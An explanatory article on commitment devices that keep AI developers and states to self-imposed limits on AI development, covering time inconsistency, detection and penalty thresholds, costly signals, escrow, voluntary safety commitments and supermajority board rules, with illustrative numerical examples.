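# Commitment mechanisms for self-imposed restrictions on AI development

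## What is a self-imposed restriction, and why would its author break it?

A self-imposed restriction on AI development is a limit that a company or a state places on its own AI work, alone or jointly with others. It might cap the size of the models a developer trains, or require certain safeguards before a release. Whoever adopts such a limit may later want to drop it, and usually keeps some power to do so. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s in house sales, savings plans and inflation policy. Their remedy is the commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive.

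In an invented example, a developer pledges not to train any model using more than a set amount of computation until it has passed a safety test. The developer's board can revoke the pledge only if 7 of the 9 directors vote to do so, and the change takes effect six months after the vote. Two outside monitors watch for training runs above the limit. Revocation here means ending or loosening the restriction by the procedure its rules provide. A breach means training a model above the limit while the pledge still stands, probably in secret.

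The pledge closely resembles an if-then commitment, as described in a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must delay training or release until specified protections are in place. Companies can adopt these commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

### A plan that stops being best

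A commitment binds the party making it to a later course of action. It is credible if others have reason to believe that the party will keep it. Slantchev (2005), in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, defines commitment as the ability, or inability, to make credible promises and threats. Even a sincere commitment may not be credible, because a plan that is best when somebody makes it can stop being best by the time they have to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

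Suppose the developer announces its pledge in January. A rival then decides whether to hold back as well, which would mean cancelling a chip order it could not replace within the year. In July the developer decides whether to keep the pledge. If both companies hold back, the developer gets 10 (all values are illustrative). If the rival holds back and the developer trains the larger model, the developer gets 13. If the rival goes ahead, the developer gets 2 by keeping the pledge and 5 by breaking it. The rival prefers to hold back only if the developer will do the same.

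In January, keeping the pledge is the better plan, because a rival that expects restraint will cancel its chip order, which gives the developer 10 instead of 5. By July the cancellation can't be reversed. The developer would now get 13 by training the model and 10 by keeping the pledge, so it trains the model. But the rival can foresee this in January, so it keeps its order. The developer then breaks a pledge that nobody believed and ends with 5. A developer that could not break its pledge would have had 10, so the freedom to break it left the developer 5 worse off. A penalty for breaking the pledge would also have prevented this, provided it was larger than 3, the gain from breaking.

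This reasoning follows *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which applied it to governments. In one of the paper's examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once houses are there, building dams and levees becomes the better policy. People who expect this build houses there anyway, and the government then protects them. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to deny it a patent, but inventors who expect this have less reason to invent.

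Their two-period proof fits in a few lines. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ what everyone else does, and S the value of the whole outcome. Others look ahead, so x₁ depends on both policies, x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A policymaker who waits for the second period and then does what is best chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

For the plan that is best from the outset, the left-hand side has one more term:

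(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ measures how much expectations about the later policy change what others do earlier. In the example, it is the effect of July's decision, through expectations, on January's chip order. By July the order has already been placed, so the developer leaves out the term containing this factor. The two plans are the same only if that term is zero, either because others do not respond to expected conduct or because their response does not affect the outcome.

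Kydland and Prescott point out that this problem can arise even when the policymaker weighs the entire future correctly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that it arises even when a government wants exactly what its citizens want. A careful and public-spirited board could therefore face the same temptation as a greedy one. The numerical example assumes that the rival foresees July perfectly, which no real rival could. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that others have some idea how later decisions will respond to circumstances.

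The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits this work with shifting economists' attention from single policy decisions to the design of institutions, and traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to it. It is less clear whether an AI company can build anything as durable as an independent central bank.

### Binding oneself and influencing others

The classic illustration of a commitment device comes from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore his orders until the ship is out of range. The wax matters as much as the rope. The crew could untie him, but he can trust them not to because they cannot hear the song. The directors in the example have no such protection, because the same people who would vote on revocation also hear about lost customers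 and faster rivals.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) studied a person who plans how to spread consumption over time and is free to reconsider. He showed that this person will generally abandon the plan if the weight they give a future pleasure depends on how far away it is, because that distance shrinks as time passes. The exception is a person who discounts the future at a constant rate, so that the weight on something t years away is kᵗ for some fixed k. That person will still choose the original plan whenever they reconsider.

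A board can fall into the same pattern if its directors give anything in the future half the weight of the present. In January they compare a gain of 6 from training the larger model in July with a harm of 8 that would follow a year later. Both are in the future, so they count as 3 and 4, and the board resolves to wait. In July the gain is immediate and counts as 6, while the harm still counts as 4. The board goes ahead, even though no director has learned anything new and no rival has acted.

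Strotz saw two sensible responses for people who know this about themselves. They can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for their later selves. Or they can choose the best plan that they will actually follow. A developer that took the second course would announce only limits that it expected to keep without precommitment, and these might be much weaker than the limits it considered ideal.

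Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, was interested in power over another person, whereas Strotz's planner struggles with a later self. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so will not persuade a seller who knows what the house is worth to him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. The seller can then accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

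In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea of binding oneself in bargaining in graduate school, from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations before writing it up. According to Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, the aid negotiations shaped the 1956 essay more than the contest with the Soviet Union did. Schelling did not apply the same tactics to people trying to control their own habits until the mid-1970s, when he joined a committee on substance abuse.

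Restraining oneself and influencing a rival call for different devices. Ulysses' ropes would hold even if nobody on shore knew about them, but a buyer's bet is useless if the seller has never heard of it. Schelling regarded a commitment that the other side cannot see and understand as a needless surrender of flexibility. So a developer that only wants to restrain its own future board needs a procedure that the board cannot easily undo. If it also wants a rival to hold back, the rival must be able to inspect the procedure and check the developer's conduct.

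One argument for writing the pledge in terms of training scale is that others can observe it, even though the danger lies in what a model can do. Schelling noted that parties often have to bargain over something observable that stands in for what they care about, just as an employer pays a salesman on sales because nobody can measure effort. Training scale may be a poor measure of danger, and the developer may later have grounds to say so.

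### Four reasons to break a restriction

The simplest reason is money, or whatever else the developer gains by going ahead. In the January-to-July example, breaking the pledge was worth 3. If demand for larger models surges, that figure might rise to 30, and a penalty the board set with 3 in mind would no longer deter the developer. A later rise in what the bound party can gain by breaking its commitment is called a power shift, and it can happen even if nobody's values change.

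Values can change too, or the people who hold them can leave. Strotz described the individual over time as an infinity of individuals, and asked at which date the maker of an irrevocable trust should count as sovereign. A board can actually become a different set of people as directors retire and investors buy control, and the successors may never have liked the pledge. This is a type shift, meaning a later change in the bound party's aims or in the people who decide for it. Kydland and Prescott observed that a change of administration in government immediately alters what others expect. A type shift can likewise do damage before any vote, because a rival that reads about new directors may stop counting on the pledge.

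A third reason to break the pledge is a rival's progress. If a competitor under no such limit trains the larger model first, the value of keeping the pledge in the example falls from 10 to 2, while breaking it yields 5. How good a reason this is depends on the pledge's purpose. If the developer wanted to get its rival to hold back too, the attempt has failed and keeping the pledge now protects little. If it wanted to avoid causing a disaster itself, most of the original case for the pledge still applies, because a second untested model adds to the danger from the first.

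Finally, the developer may learn that the restriction was a mistake, which may be a good reason to drop it. The scale limit might catch harmless models, or the safety test might be flawed. The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes how tests of dangerous capabilities can err in both directions. A model may seem capable because it has memorised similar tasks, or seem harmless until somebody prompts it differently or trains it further. Strotz thought that people do not precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. They accept some disadvantages to keep their options open, which is sometimes the right choice.

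The fourth reason is a convenient excuse for a developer acting on any of the other three. Schelling wrote that a party that wants to back down needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the other side will accept. A board that wants the revenue has a strong incentive to announce that the science has changed, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence will struggle to tell an honest correction from a pretext. Much therefore depends on who has the authority to release the developer from its commitment.

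### Who can release the bound party

Schelling distinguishes two kinds of commitment. A promise is made to the other party in a bargain, who can waive it. The house buyer's bet is made with an outsider, and it works only as long as the seller cannot get the outsider to cancel it. AI restrictions also differ in who they are made to and who can cancel them, depending on who adopts them.

| Who adopts the restriction | Who can release the bound party |
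|---|---|
| One company, by a public pledge | The company itself, under its own rules: in the example, 7 of 9 directors |
| Several companies, by agreement | The other companies, on the terms that the agreement sets |
| A state, by its own law | The legislature, by amending or repealing the law |
| Several states, by treaty | The other parties, by consent; a withdrawal clause, if there is one, also lets a state leave on its own |

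A company acting alone is in the weakest position to make its pledge believable, because it can release itself from the pledge. It can become more credible by signing a contract with someone who could sue if the company broke it. Schelling remarked that the right to be sued, odd as it sounds, is a privilege for a corporation, because nobody would accept its promises without that right.

An agreement among several companies gives them the power to release one another from a restriction, and they may be willing to use it. Schelling warned that if a house buyer commits to a maximum price by making a bet with a third party, the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. If larger models become more profitable for every company at once, each has a reason to release the others without being paid. Schelling suggested placing bets with many people, so that bringing them all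 into the negotiation would cost too much. A treaty can face the same danger if all its parties want to abandon it at the same time.

A national law that caps private training runs is an outside constraint on the companies. It is self-imposed only for the state, which limits its own country's AI work by passing it. A legislature can usually repeal what it has passed, though not always quickly. Schelling gives the example of American negotiators whose position Congress has fixed by law, when Congress will plainly not reconvene before the talks end. Congress has the power to release them but cannot use it in time, so for the length of the talks the law is nearly as good as an irrevocable commitment.

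The developer in the example has left its own board with the power to lift the restriction, and relies on three devices to make the restriction harder to escape. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority to approve a change, here 7 of 9, so any three directors can block one. A timelock requires a delay between the decision to change a restriction and the change taking effect, much as the time lock on a bank vault leaves a robber with little to gain by threatening the clerk. Redundant monitors are two or more monitors that can each detect a breach alone, and they guard against the company starting training without a vote.

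## What makes a restriction costly to break?

The developer in the example will keep its pledge if it expects to lose by breaking it. That depends on what it hopes to gain, how long it must wait, how likely somebody is to stop it and what it then has to pay. Breaking the restriction pays if

δᵀ(1 − d)G > C + dL.

Here G is the developer's gain from a successful breach, and T is the number of months before the gain arrives. Each month of waiting multiplies the value of the gain by a discount factor δ, slightly less than 1. The probability that somebody detects and stops the breach is d. If that happens, the developer gains nothing and incurs a penalty L. The attempt costs C in either case. The left-hand side is therefore the expected gain and the right-hand side the expected cost.

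### Working through the condition

Suppose that a successful breach is worth 100, the developer needs six months to train the model and profit from it, and the monthly discount factor δ is 0.97. Only one monitor is working, and it catches half of all breaches. The attempt costs 10, and the penalty for being caught is 40. (These values are illustrative and use a different scale from the January-to-July example.) Six months of discounting reduce the gain from 100 to 83.3, and a 50% chance of getting it is worth 41.6. The expected cost is 30, made up of 10 for the attempt and 20 for the 50% chance of the penalty. The developer therefore has an expected net gain of 11.6 from breaking the pledge.

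If the second monitor starts work and catches breaches independently of the first, d rises to 0.75. The expected gain falls to 20.8, the expected cost rises to 40, and the developer keeps its pledge. But if demand for larger models then doubles the gain to 200, the expected gain returns to 41.6, which exceeds the expected cost, and the developer does better by breaking the pledge.

Better detection counts twice, because it makes the gain less likely and the penalty more likely. Rearranging the condition gives the probability of detection at which the developer is indifferent:

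d* = (δᵀG − C) / (δᵀG + L).

This is 59% with a gain of 100, 76% with a gain of 200, and 94% with a gain of 1,000. At a gain of 200, it is only just above what the two monitors provide, so a penalty of 43 instead of 40 would have saved the pledge.

The terms take different values for each route out of the restriction. Formal revocation happens in the open and incurs no penalty, so d is 0 and adding monitors makes no difference. The developer only has to compare δᵀG with C. If a gain of 100 arrives as soon as the six-month timelock ends, revocation is worthwhile whenever winning over seven directors costs less than 83.

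G should also be net of any harm that the breach does to the developer itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a deliberately simple model of an agreement to restrain an AI race. The side that defects first becomes more likely to win, but both sides lose the agreement's protection against catastrophe. In this model, an agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the danger and if the first defector gets only a small head start. But a developer that doubts the danger will subtract very little from its gain, so the developers least worried about catastrophe have the most to gain from a breach.

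### Detection has to come in time

A breach counts towards d only if somebody detects it early enough to stop it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how early that is for two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development, one of them six months behind the other. In its example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause. A country that secretly resumes work gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if the other finds out and resumes the race. A country that cheats therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5. With no discounting and no cost of the attempt, the formula for d* gives 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%, so monitoring that catches one third of breaches in time would be enough to deter cheating. The threat to resume the race is believable because the betrayed country would get only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

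A country might want more protection than this, since a rival that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The payoffs are also assumptions. They follow from the values placed on survival and strategic control, and Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to base those values on.

In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later needs less time to catch up. The trailing country would need 12 months to reach the frozen leader if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year in, and 5.7 months after two years. An inspection that uncovers cheating after ten months would therefore be early enough if the cheating began at the start, but too late if it began a year in. More intensive monitoring could compensate, but after 18.9 months the amount needed would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating.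 Halving the price of monitoring would extend that limit to 31.8 months. A developer's pledge has the same weakness, because faster chips shorten the training run that monitors are looking for, so d can fall even if the monitors are as good as ever.

### Costs that bind and costs that only inform

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, looked for ways to make a commitment hold in a harder case than a company's pledge. They imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI so powerful that it could get its way against any adversary indefinitely. Adversaries who expect the United States to use this power to destroy their independence might start a war first. To prevent this, the United States would have to convince them in advance that it won't.

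Four of the devices they consider come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), which classifies costs by when a party incurs them and whether they depend on what the party does later. The developer examples below are invented.

| Device | When the party pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | A developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money already spent on a safety laboratory |
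| Installment cost | Later | No | Ten years of monitors' fees, owed whatever it does |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: the party recovers it by keeping its word | A deposit that it gets back if it keeps the pledge |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the party pays only if it breaks its word | A penalty clause in a contract |

Patell and Guest add a fifth device, the foreclosure guarantee, which makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible instead of expensive.

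A developer bears sunk and installment costs whether it keeps or breaks its pledge, so they cancel out of the break-even condition. A deposit or a penalty clause adds to L. A sunk cost cannot change what a party will want to do later, but it might still reveal what the party already wants. Political scientists therefore tend to treat tying hands as commitment and sinking costs as signalling, following a distinction that James Fearon drew in 1997, as Martin (2010) recounts in *International Institutions*.

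Patell and Guest argue that a costly signal cannot show sincerity in the case they study. Such a signal normally works because a sincere party is willing to give up more to send it than an insincere one. In their formal game, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A can pay a sum m to signal restraint. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If B holds off, A gets its advantage, and an aggressive A gains V by using it.

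Suppose c is 20 and V is 50 (both illustrative), and that B will attack unless A pays. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the same war and also gain 50. Any payment too large for the aggressive state would also be too large for the restrained one, so B cannot use a payment to tell which of them it faces.

The January-to-July example gives a similar result. A developer that will keep its pledge whatever happens gets 2 if its rival goes ahead and 10 if the rival holds back. A developer that intends to cheat gets 5 and 13 in the same two cases. The rival's trust is therefore worth 8 to either developer, so both would pay the same amount for a laboratory that made them look sincere.

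Real people may be easier to persuade than State B. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports a survey experiment in which both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved members of the Israeli parliament thought a country was. Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory, varying the type and size of the cost it had accepted. All four types of cost made the threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. These experiments concerned threats to fight, where a bluffer has less reason to accept the cost than a country that intends to follow through. They also measured whether people believe a signal, not whether they should. A developer that spends heavily on safety might therefore win trust without giving anyone a good reason to trust it.

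Installment costs have the same defect, and Quek points out that a party may also stop paying the installments. A developer that promises to fund outside monitors for ten years could cancel in the third year unless it also commits by contract to keep paying.

A penalty for breaking the commitment can work without revealing a state's intentions. In Patell and Guest's game, a penalty of at least V (50 in the illustration) leaves even an aggressive state with nothing to gain from using its advantage. Both types accept the penalty and then refrain. B still does not know which type it faces, but it no longer needs to. The same threshold applies to a deposit that the state forfeits by breaking its word. Accepting the penalty also reveals a state's intentions only in the special case where the aggressive type is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once than accept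 a binding penalty.

### When the gain grows or the decision-makers change

A penalty of 50 is enough to deter a violation only while the gain from it doesn't rise above 50. Patell and Guest think power shifts are an especially serious problem with AI. If powerful AI makes a country much richer, a sum that would be ruinous today may become trivial. Reputational penalties could also weaken. Other governments punish a country for breaking a promise by treating it differently in later dealings. A country that no longer needs those governments can ignore the punishment. American voters might not object to a broken promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it. So a single power shift could both increase the gain and reduce the penalty.

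One remedy is to set the penalty as a share of the gain. With the example's two monitors and a six-month wait, a penalty of 28% of the gain would deter a breach however large the gain became. With one monitor, the penalty would have to be 83%. However, someone would have to measure the gain, and a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

The other problem that Patell and Guest identify is type shift, a change in a state's aims. Most signalling models assume that these aims stay fixed. In the paper's last appendix, a restrained state becomes aggressive with probability p before it acquires its advantage. If B would lose c by going to war and V_B by trusting a state that then turns on it, B will refrain from war only if p is at most c/V_B. If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from misplaced trust (again illustrative), it can tolerate a risk of 20%. A 5% chance of a hostile change each year becomes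 23% over five years, so a commitment that reassures B for a year or two may not reassure it for five.

This calculation assumes that a state that turns aggressive will use its advantage, but it will do so only if its gain exceeds the penalty. If A had accepted a penalty large enough to deter even an aggressive state, a change of type would make no difference. Type shift is therefore a problem partly because the penalty is too low. A board that wants its pledge to last should choose a penalty that would deter the successors it fears most, even if a much smaller one would deter its current members.

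Power shift and type shift may also happen together. Patell and Guest suggest that adversaries will expect American aims to become more aggressive as the United States gets closer to dominance. The prospect of large profits could similarly change the aims of a company's board.

### Putting assets in escrow

In an escrow, an independent third party holds assets for the parties to an agreement. In Patell and Guest's version, the United States would hand over money or other resources and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. This is a reducible cost, and in principle it could be as large as necessary. An escrow also does not rely on angry voters or the goodwill of other countries.

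If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an insincere state can wait to get it back and then break its commitment. Patell and Guest propose leaving the assets in escrow indefinitely but letting their owner keep using them. AI chips would suit this well because the United States could house many of them in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the third party could return the deposit some years after the United States reaches a particular level of AI capability. That would protect adversaries only temporarily, but they could use the time to negotiate or catch up.

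The amount is also hard to set. The largest deposit that is politically possible may be too small to deter an aggressive state, especially after a power shift. In the developer's case, if the gain rose from 100 to 1,000 with both monitors working, the penalty would have to rise from 40 to 265. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as historical artefacts. Depositing chips might partly solve the problem for a developer, because whatever makes larger models more profitable should also make computing power more valuable. But chips age quickly, and a developer might not much mind losing old ones.

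Finally, a state powerful enough to dominate its adversaries might take its deposit back by force. The third party could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack. The state would then have to strike its adversary and the escrow at the same time.

A penalty also needs somebody willing to impose it. Patell and Guest discuss making penalties automatic and cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent. Under the United Nations resolution that accompanied it, a participant could report a serious violation to the Security Council. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. However, a false or manipulated report could also trigger an automatic penalty, and the larger the penalty, the more such a report would hurt a party that had kept its word.

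### Removing the option

Patell and Guest consider building AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that will not use them even on their operator's orders. If such a foreclosure guarantee worked perfectly, adversaries would not need to ask how much the United States might gain by breaking its word. But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Adversaries would also have to verify that the systems they know about comply and that no secret ones exist. Even a compliant system could contribute to ordinary research that later produces weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

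The developer's pledge is simpler, because it limits only the size of a training run and not what the resulting model may do. The developer could make the pledge harder to break by selling most of its chips, although it could still rent others. Chips designed to block training runs above the limit would come closer to making a breach impossible.

### From states to companies

Patell and Guest's most pessimistic conclusions concern a state too powerful for anyone to punish. A company is usually in a weaker position, because a court can make it pay a contractual penalty and it has no army to take back a deposit. Tied hands and escrow should therefore work better for a developer than for the United States in their scenario, at least while the developer's own government wants the restriction to hold. The argument about sunk costs applies wherever an insincere developer has at least as much to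 gain from its rivals' trust as a sincere one. Penalties must keep pace with the gain from breaking the restriction for companies as well as states. The limit on p must be recalculated with new values, because a rival company that loses trust in the pledge would resume the race rather than start a war.

*Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that companies may judge costs differently from governments. A fine that a ministry considers severe might look to a company like an ordinary expense.

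Neither a state nor a company has to prove its restraint with complete certainty. Patell and Guest think that restraint becomes much easier to demonstrate if adversaries already doubt that the United States could or would dominate them, since a modest increase in confidence may then be enough to prevent a war. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers can be more careful if they know that others are being careful, and that without credible signals they will cut more corners on safety.

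### Voluntary commitments and general penalties

A self-imposed penalty binds only the developers who accept it, and some will refuse. A government could instead punish everyone who takes risks, whether or not they have promised anything. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares these approaches in a model of an AI race.

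Two teams compete for a large prize. In each round, a team can work safely, which costs money and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed s. If the two finish together, they share the prize. A team that wins by working unsafely loses everything with probability p_r.

Suppose unsafe teams work s times as fast as safe ones but run a risk p_r of losing everything. If the prize is much larger than any income along the way, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when s(1 − p_r) is less than 1. But an unsafe team always beats a safe one to the prize, so safe work spreads only if the risk is even higher. Han and colleagues assume that teams copy whatever succeeds, and in their model safe work prevails when (1 − p_r)(s + s/2) is less than 1/2. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are risks of 33% and 78%. At risks between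 these thresholds, both teams would be better off working safely, but imitation leads them to work unsafely.

Before the race, each team can offer to commit to working safely, and the commitment takes effect if both agree. Han and colleagues allow five strategies, referred to here by descriptive names instead of their abbreviations.

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | How it works | Punishes a partner that cheats? |
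|---|---|---|---|
| Open risk-taker | No | Unsafely | No |
| Independent safe team | No | Safely | No |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafely | No |
| Passive partner | Yes | Safely if the other team commits, otherwise unsafely | No |
| Enforcer | Yes | Safely if the other team commits, otherwise unsafely | Yes |

Punishment removes the gain from cheating by slowing the cheating team down. In the main simulations, that team's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe team. The team that enforces the punishment also loses some speed. In a second version, an outside institution does the punishing, so no team has to act as enforcer or lose speed by doing so.

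Voluntary commitments did better than general punishment in two situations. When the risk was low and punishment slowed the enforcer little and the punished team a lot, punishing all unsafe work suppressed risk-taking that would have left both teams better off. Under voluntary commitments, open risk-takers had promised nothing, so they escaped punishment and prevailed. When the risk was between the two thresholds and punishment slowed the enforcer as much as the punished team, general punishment often failed to prevent unsafe work. Voluntary commitments reduced it, because enforcers worked safely only with a team that had also committed and so did not fall behind open risk-takers. Some teams that committed and then cheated survived when punishment was inefficient. At very high risks, teams worked safely under either system. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

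The model reveals little about whether a developer can escape detection, because a team that cheats in one round can be punished in the next. It also treats developers as interchangeable teams that meet in pairs and imitate one another. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which restates the result, leaves open how commitments and incentives would combine in a more complex network.

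A more serious limitation for AI policy is that, in the model, a team that causes a disaster loses its own winnings but harms nobody else. Unsafe work can therefore count as better for the group even when the chance of disaster is as high as 33%. If a disaster would also harm the public, the case for not punishing teams that openly take risks applies only to much smaller risks, and a developer that declines to make any pledge may be the one that most needs a restriction.

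## How much harder does a supermajority rule make revocation?

The difficulty of winning seven of the nine directors' votes depends on how many already want to revoke the pledge. If six do, only one more needs persuading, but if two do, five more need persuading.

### Counting independent votes

Suppose that each of n directors favours revocation with probability p, and that knowing how one director votes reveals nothing about the others. The chance that exactly j of them vote to revoke is C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j directors out of n. Revocation needs at least k votes, so its probability is the sum of these terms from j = k to j = n:

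P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

Suppose p is 0.4 for each of the nine directors (all probabilities in this example are illustrative). There are 36 ways to choose seven directors, and the chance that a given seven vote yes while the other two vote no is 0.4⁷ × 0.6², or about 0.06%. The chance of exactly seven yes votes is therefore 2.1%. Adding the chances of eight or nine brings the total to 2.5%. Under a simple majority rule, five votes would be enough, and the chance would be 26.7%. Requiring two more votes makes revocation about ten times less likely.

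### Directors who change their minds together

Real directors read the same sales figures and hear from the same investors. Suppose that one time in five the whole board comes under shared pressure, such as a rival's release, and each director then favours revocation with probability 0.8. The rest of the time the probability is 0.3. Each director still favours revocation 40% of the time, but their views are now correlated.

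| Votes needed, out of 9 | Chance if directors decide independently | Chance with the shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| 6 | 9.9% | 20.3% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 15.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| 9 | 0.03% | 2.7% |

The shared pressure hardly changes the chance of revocation under a simple majority rule, but it makes revocation six times as likely under the 7-of-9 rule. Once the pressure is taken into account, raising the threshold from five votes to seven cuts the chance of revocation by less than half. The board reaches seven votes 74% of the time under pressure and 0.4% of the time without it, so nearly 98% of revocations under the 7-of-9 rule happen when the pressure is present. If the pressure were strong enough to persuade every director, even a unanimity rule would allow revocation one time in five.

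A board worried about this could raise the threshold or choose directors who are less exposed to the pressure. Suppose three of the nine have no stake in the company's profits and favour revocation with probability 0.4 whatever happens. The chance of seven votes falls from 15.1% to 7.8%. That is slightly better than requiring eight votes from the original directors, and it doesn't let any two directors block revocation. It works only if the three are insulated from the pressure, which is hard to establish before the pressure begins.

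These odds are for a single vote. If the board votes once a year for five years, and each result is unaffected by earlier ones, the chance that at least one vote succeeds is 12% with independent directors and 56% with the shared pressure. Directors' opinions carry over from year to year, so the true increase would probably be smaller. Still, a rule that lets supporters of revocation call a vote at any time is weaker than one that makes them wait after a defeat.

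The analysis above assumes that revocation is a failure, but the shared pressure to revoke might be good evidence that the restriction was a mistake. In that case, a high threshold could block a justified change.

### Ways around the threshold

Whoever appoints the directors can change the odds of revocation without changing the rule. If investors replace three of the nine directors with people certain to vote for revocation, only four of the other six need to agree. With independent votes and p still at 0.4, that happens 17.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% before. Appointing three directors who will never vote to revoke strengthens the pledge instead, because the other six cannot revoke it on their own as long as those three keep their seats.

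Enlarging the board can also weaken a supermajority rule. If the developer's rules require seven votes, rather than seven-ninths of the votes, expanding the board from nine to 15 would let a minority revoke the restriction. Requiring a fraction of all directors is safer. The rule is weaker if it counts only the directors present, because opponents who miss the meeting are left out of the total.

A board may not need to revoke the pledge if it can decide what the pledge means. For example, the developer might split one large training run into several smaller ones and argue that none exceeds the limit. If five directors can approve that reading, five votes are enough to end the restriction in practice, even though formal revocation requires seven. Sending such questions to an outside arbitrator prevents this only if the board cannot choose or dismiss the arbitrator with five votes.

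Finally, the directors might change the voting rule. Suppose revoking the pledge takes 7 of 9 votes, but an ordinary majority can amend the clause that sets this threshold. Five directors can then lower the threshold to five and revoke the pledge. If the same five favour both steps, the chance of revocation is 26.7%, the same as without the supermajority rule.

### Entrenching the amendment rule

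A rule is entrenched if changing it takes more than an ordinary decision. The simplest way to entrench the 7-of-9 rule is to apply it to itself, so that lowering the threshold also takes seven votes. Without this, the effective threshold is the fewest votes needed to remove the restriction through any sequence of permitted steps.

A clause written by the board can bind only the board. If shareholders can amend the company's charter by a simple majority, or replace the directors, revoking the restriction is only as hard as getting enough shareholders to do either. Even if the charter is entrenched, whoever can change company law could still override it. A developer cannot remove every such authority, but it can choose one that is hard to persuade or has little interest in ending the restriction.

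Entrenchment also lets one group of directors restrict its successors. If five directors can adopt a rule that takes seven to repeal, a temporary majority could lock in its preferences. Requiring seven votes to adopt the rule would make adoption as difficult as repeal, but the board would adopt fewer restrictions.

### What legislatures show

Evidence suggests that supermajority rules affect decisions when legislators follow them. In *Supermajority Voting Requirements for Tax Increases*, Knight (2000) studied American states, some of which require more than a simple majority of the legislature to raise taxes. States that adopt such a rule may already differ from others in their attitudes to taxation, so a simple comparison could mislead. Knight used repeated observations of the same states to account for lasting differences between them, and statistical methods meant to correct for states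 choosing their own rules. He concluded that the requirements reduced taxes.

That result applies only partly to the developer. A state's supermajority rule is often written into its constitution, and courts can strike down a tax that violates it. There may be no one outside the developer with similar power to enforce the pledge.

The United States Senate had a rule with a high threshold but no such outside authority. Under Rule XXII, ending debate on a change to the Senate's rules requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting. In November 2013, the Democratic majority wanted to let a simple majority end debate on most nominations, but it was well short of two-thirds. Its leader, Harry Reid, raised a point of order, claiming that a simple majority was already enough for every nomination except those to the Supreme Court. The presiding officer ruled against him, as the text required.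 Reid appealed to the full Senate, which overturned the ruling by a simple majority.

That vote set a precedent that changed the Senate's practice without changing the text of its rule. In April 2017 a Republican majority used the same method to extend the new practice to Supreme Court nominees. Amending the rule openly could have required as many as 67 votes to end debate, whereas reinterpreting it took at most 51. The written threshold failed because the senators it constrained could reinterpret it with fewer votes than it required.

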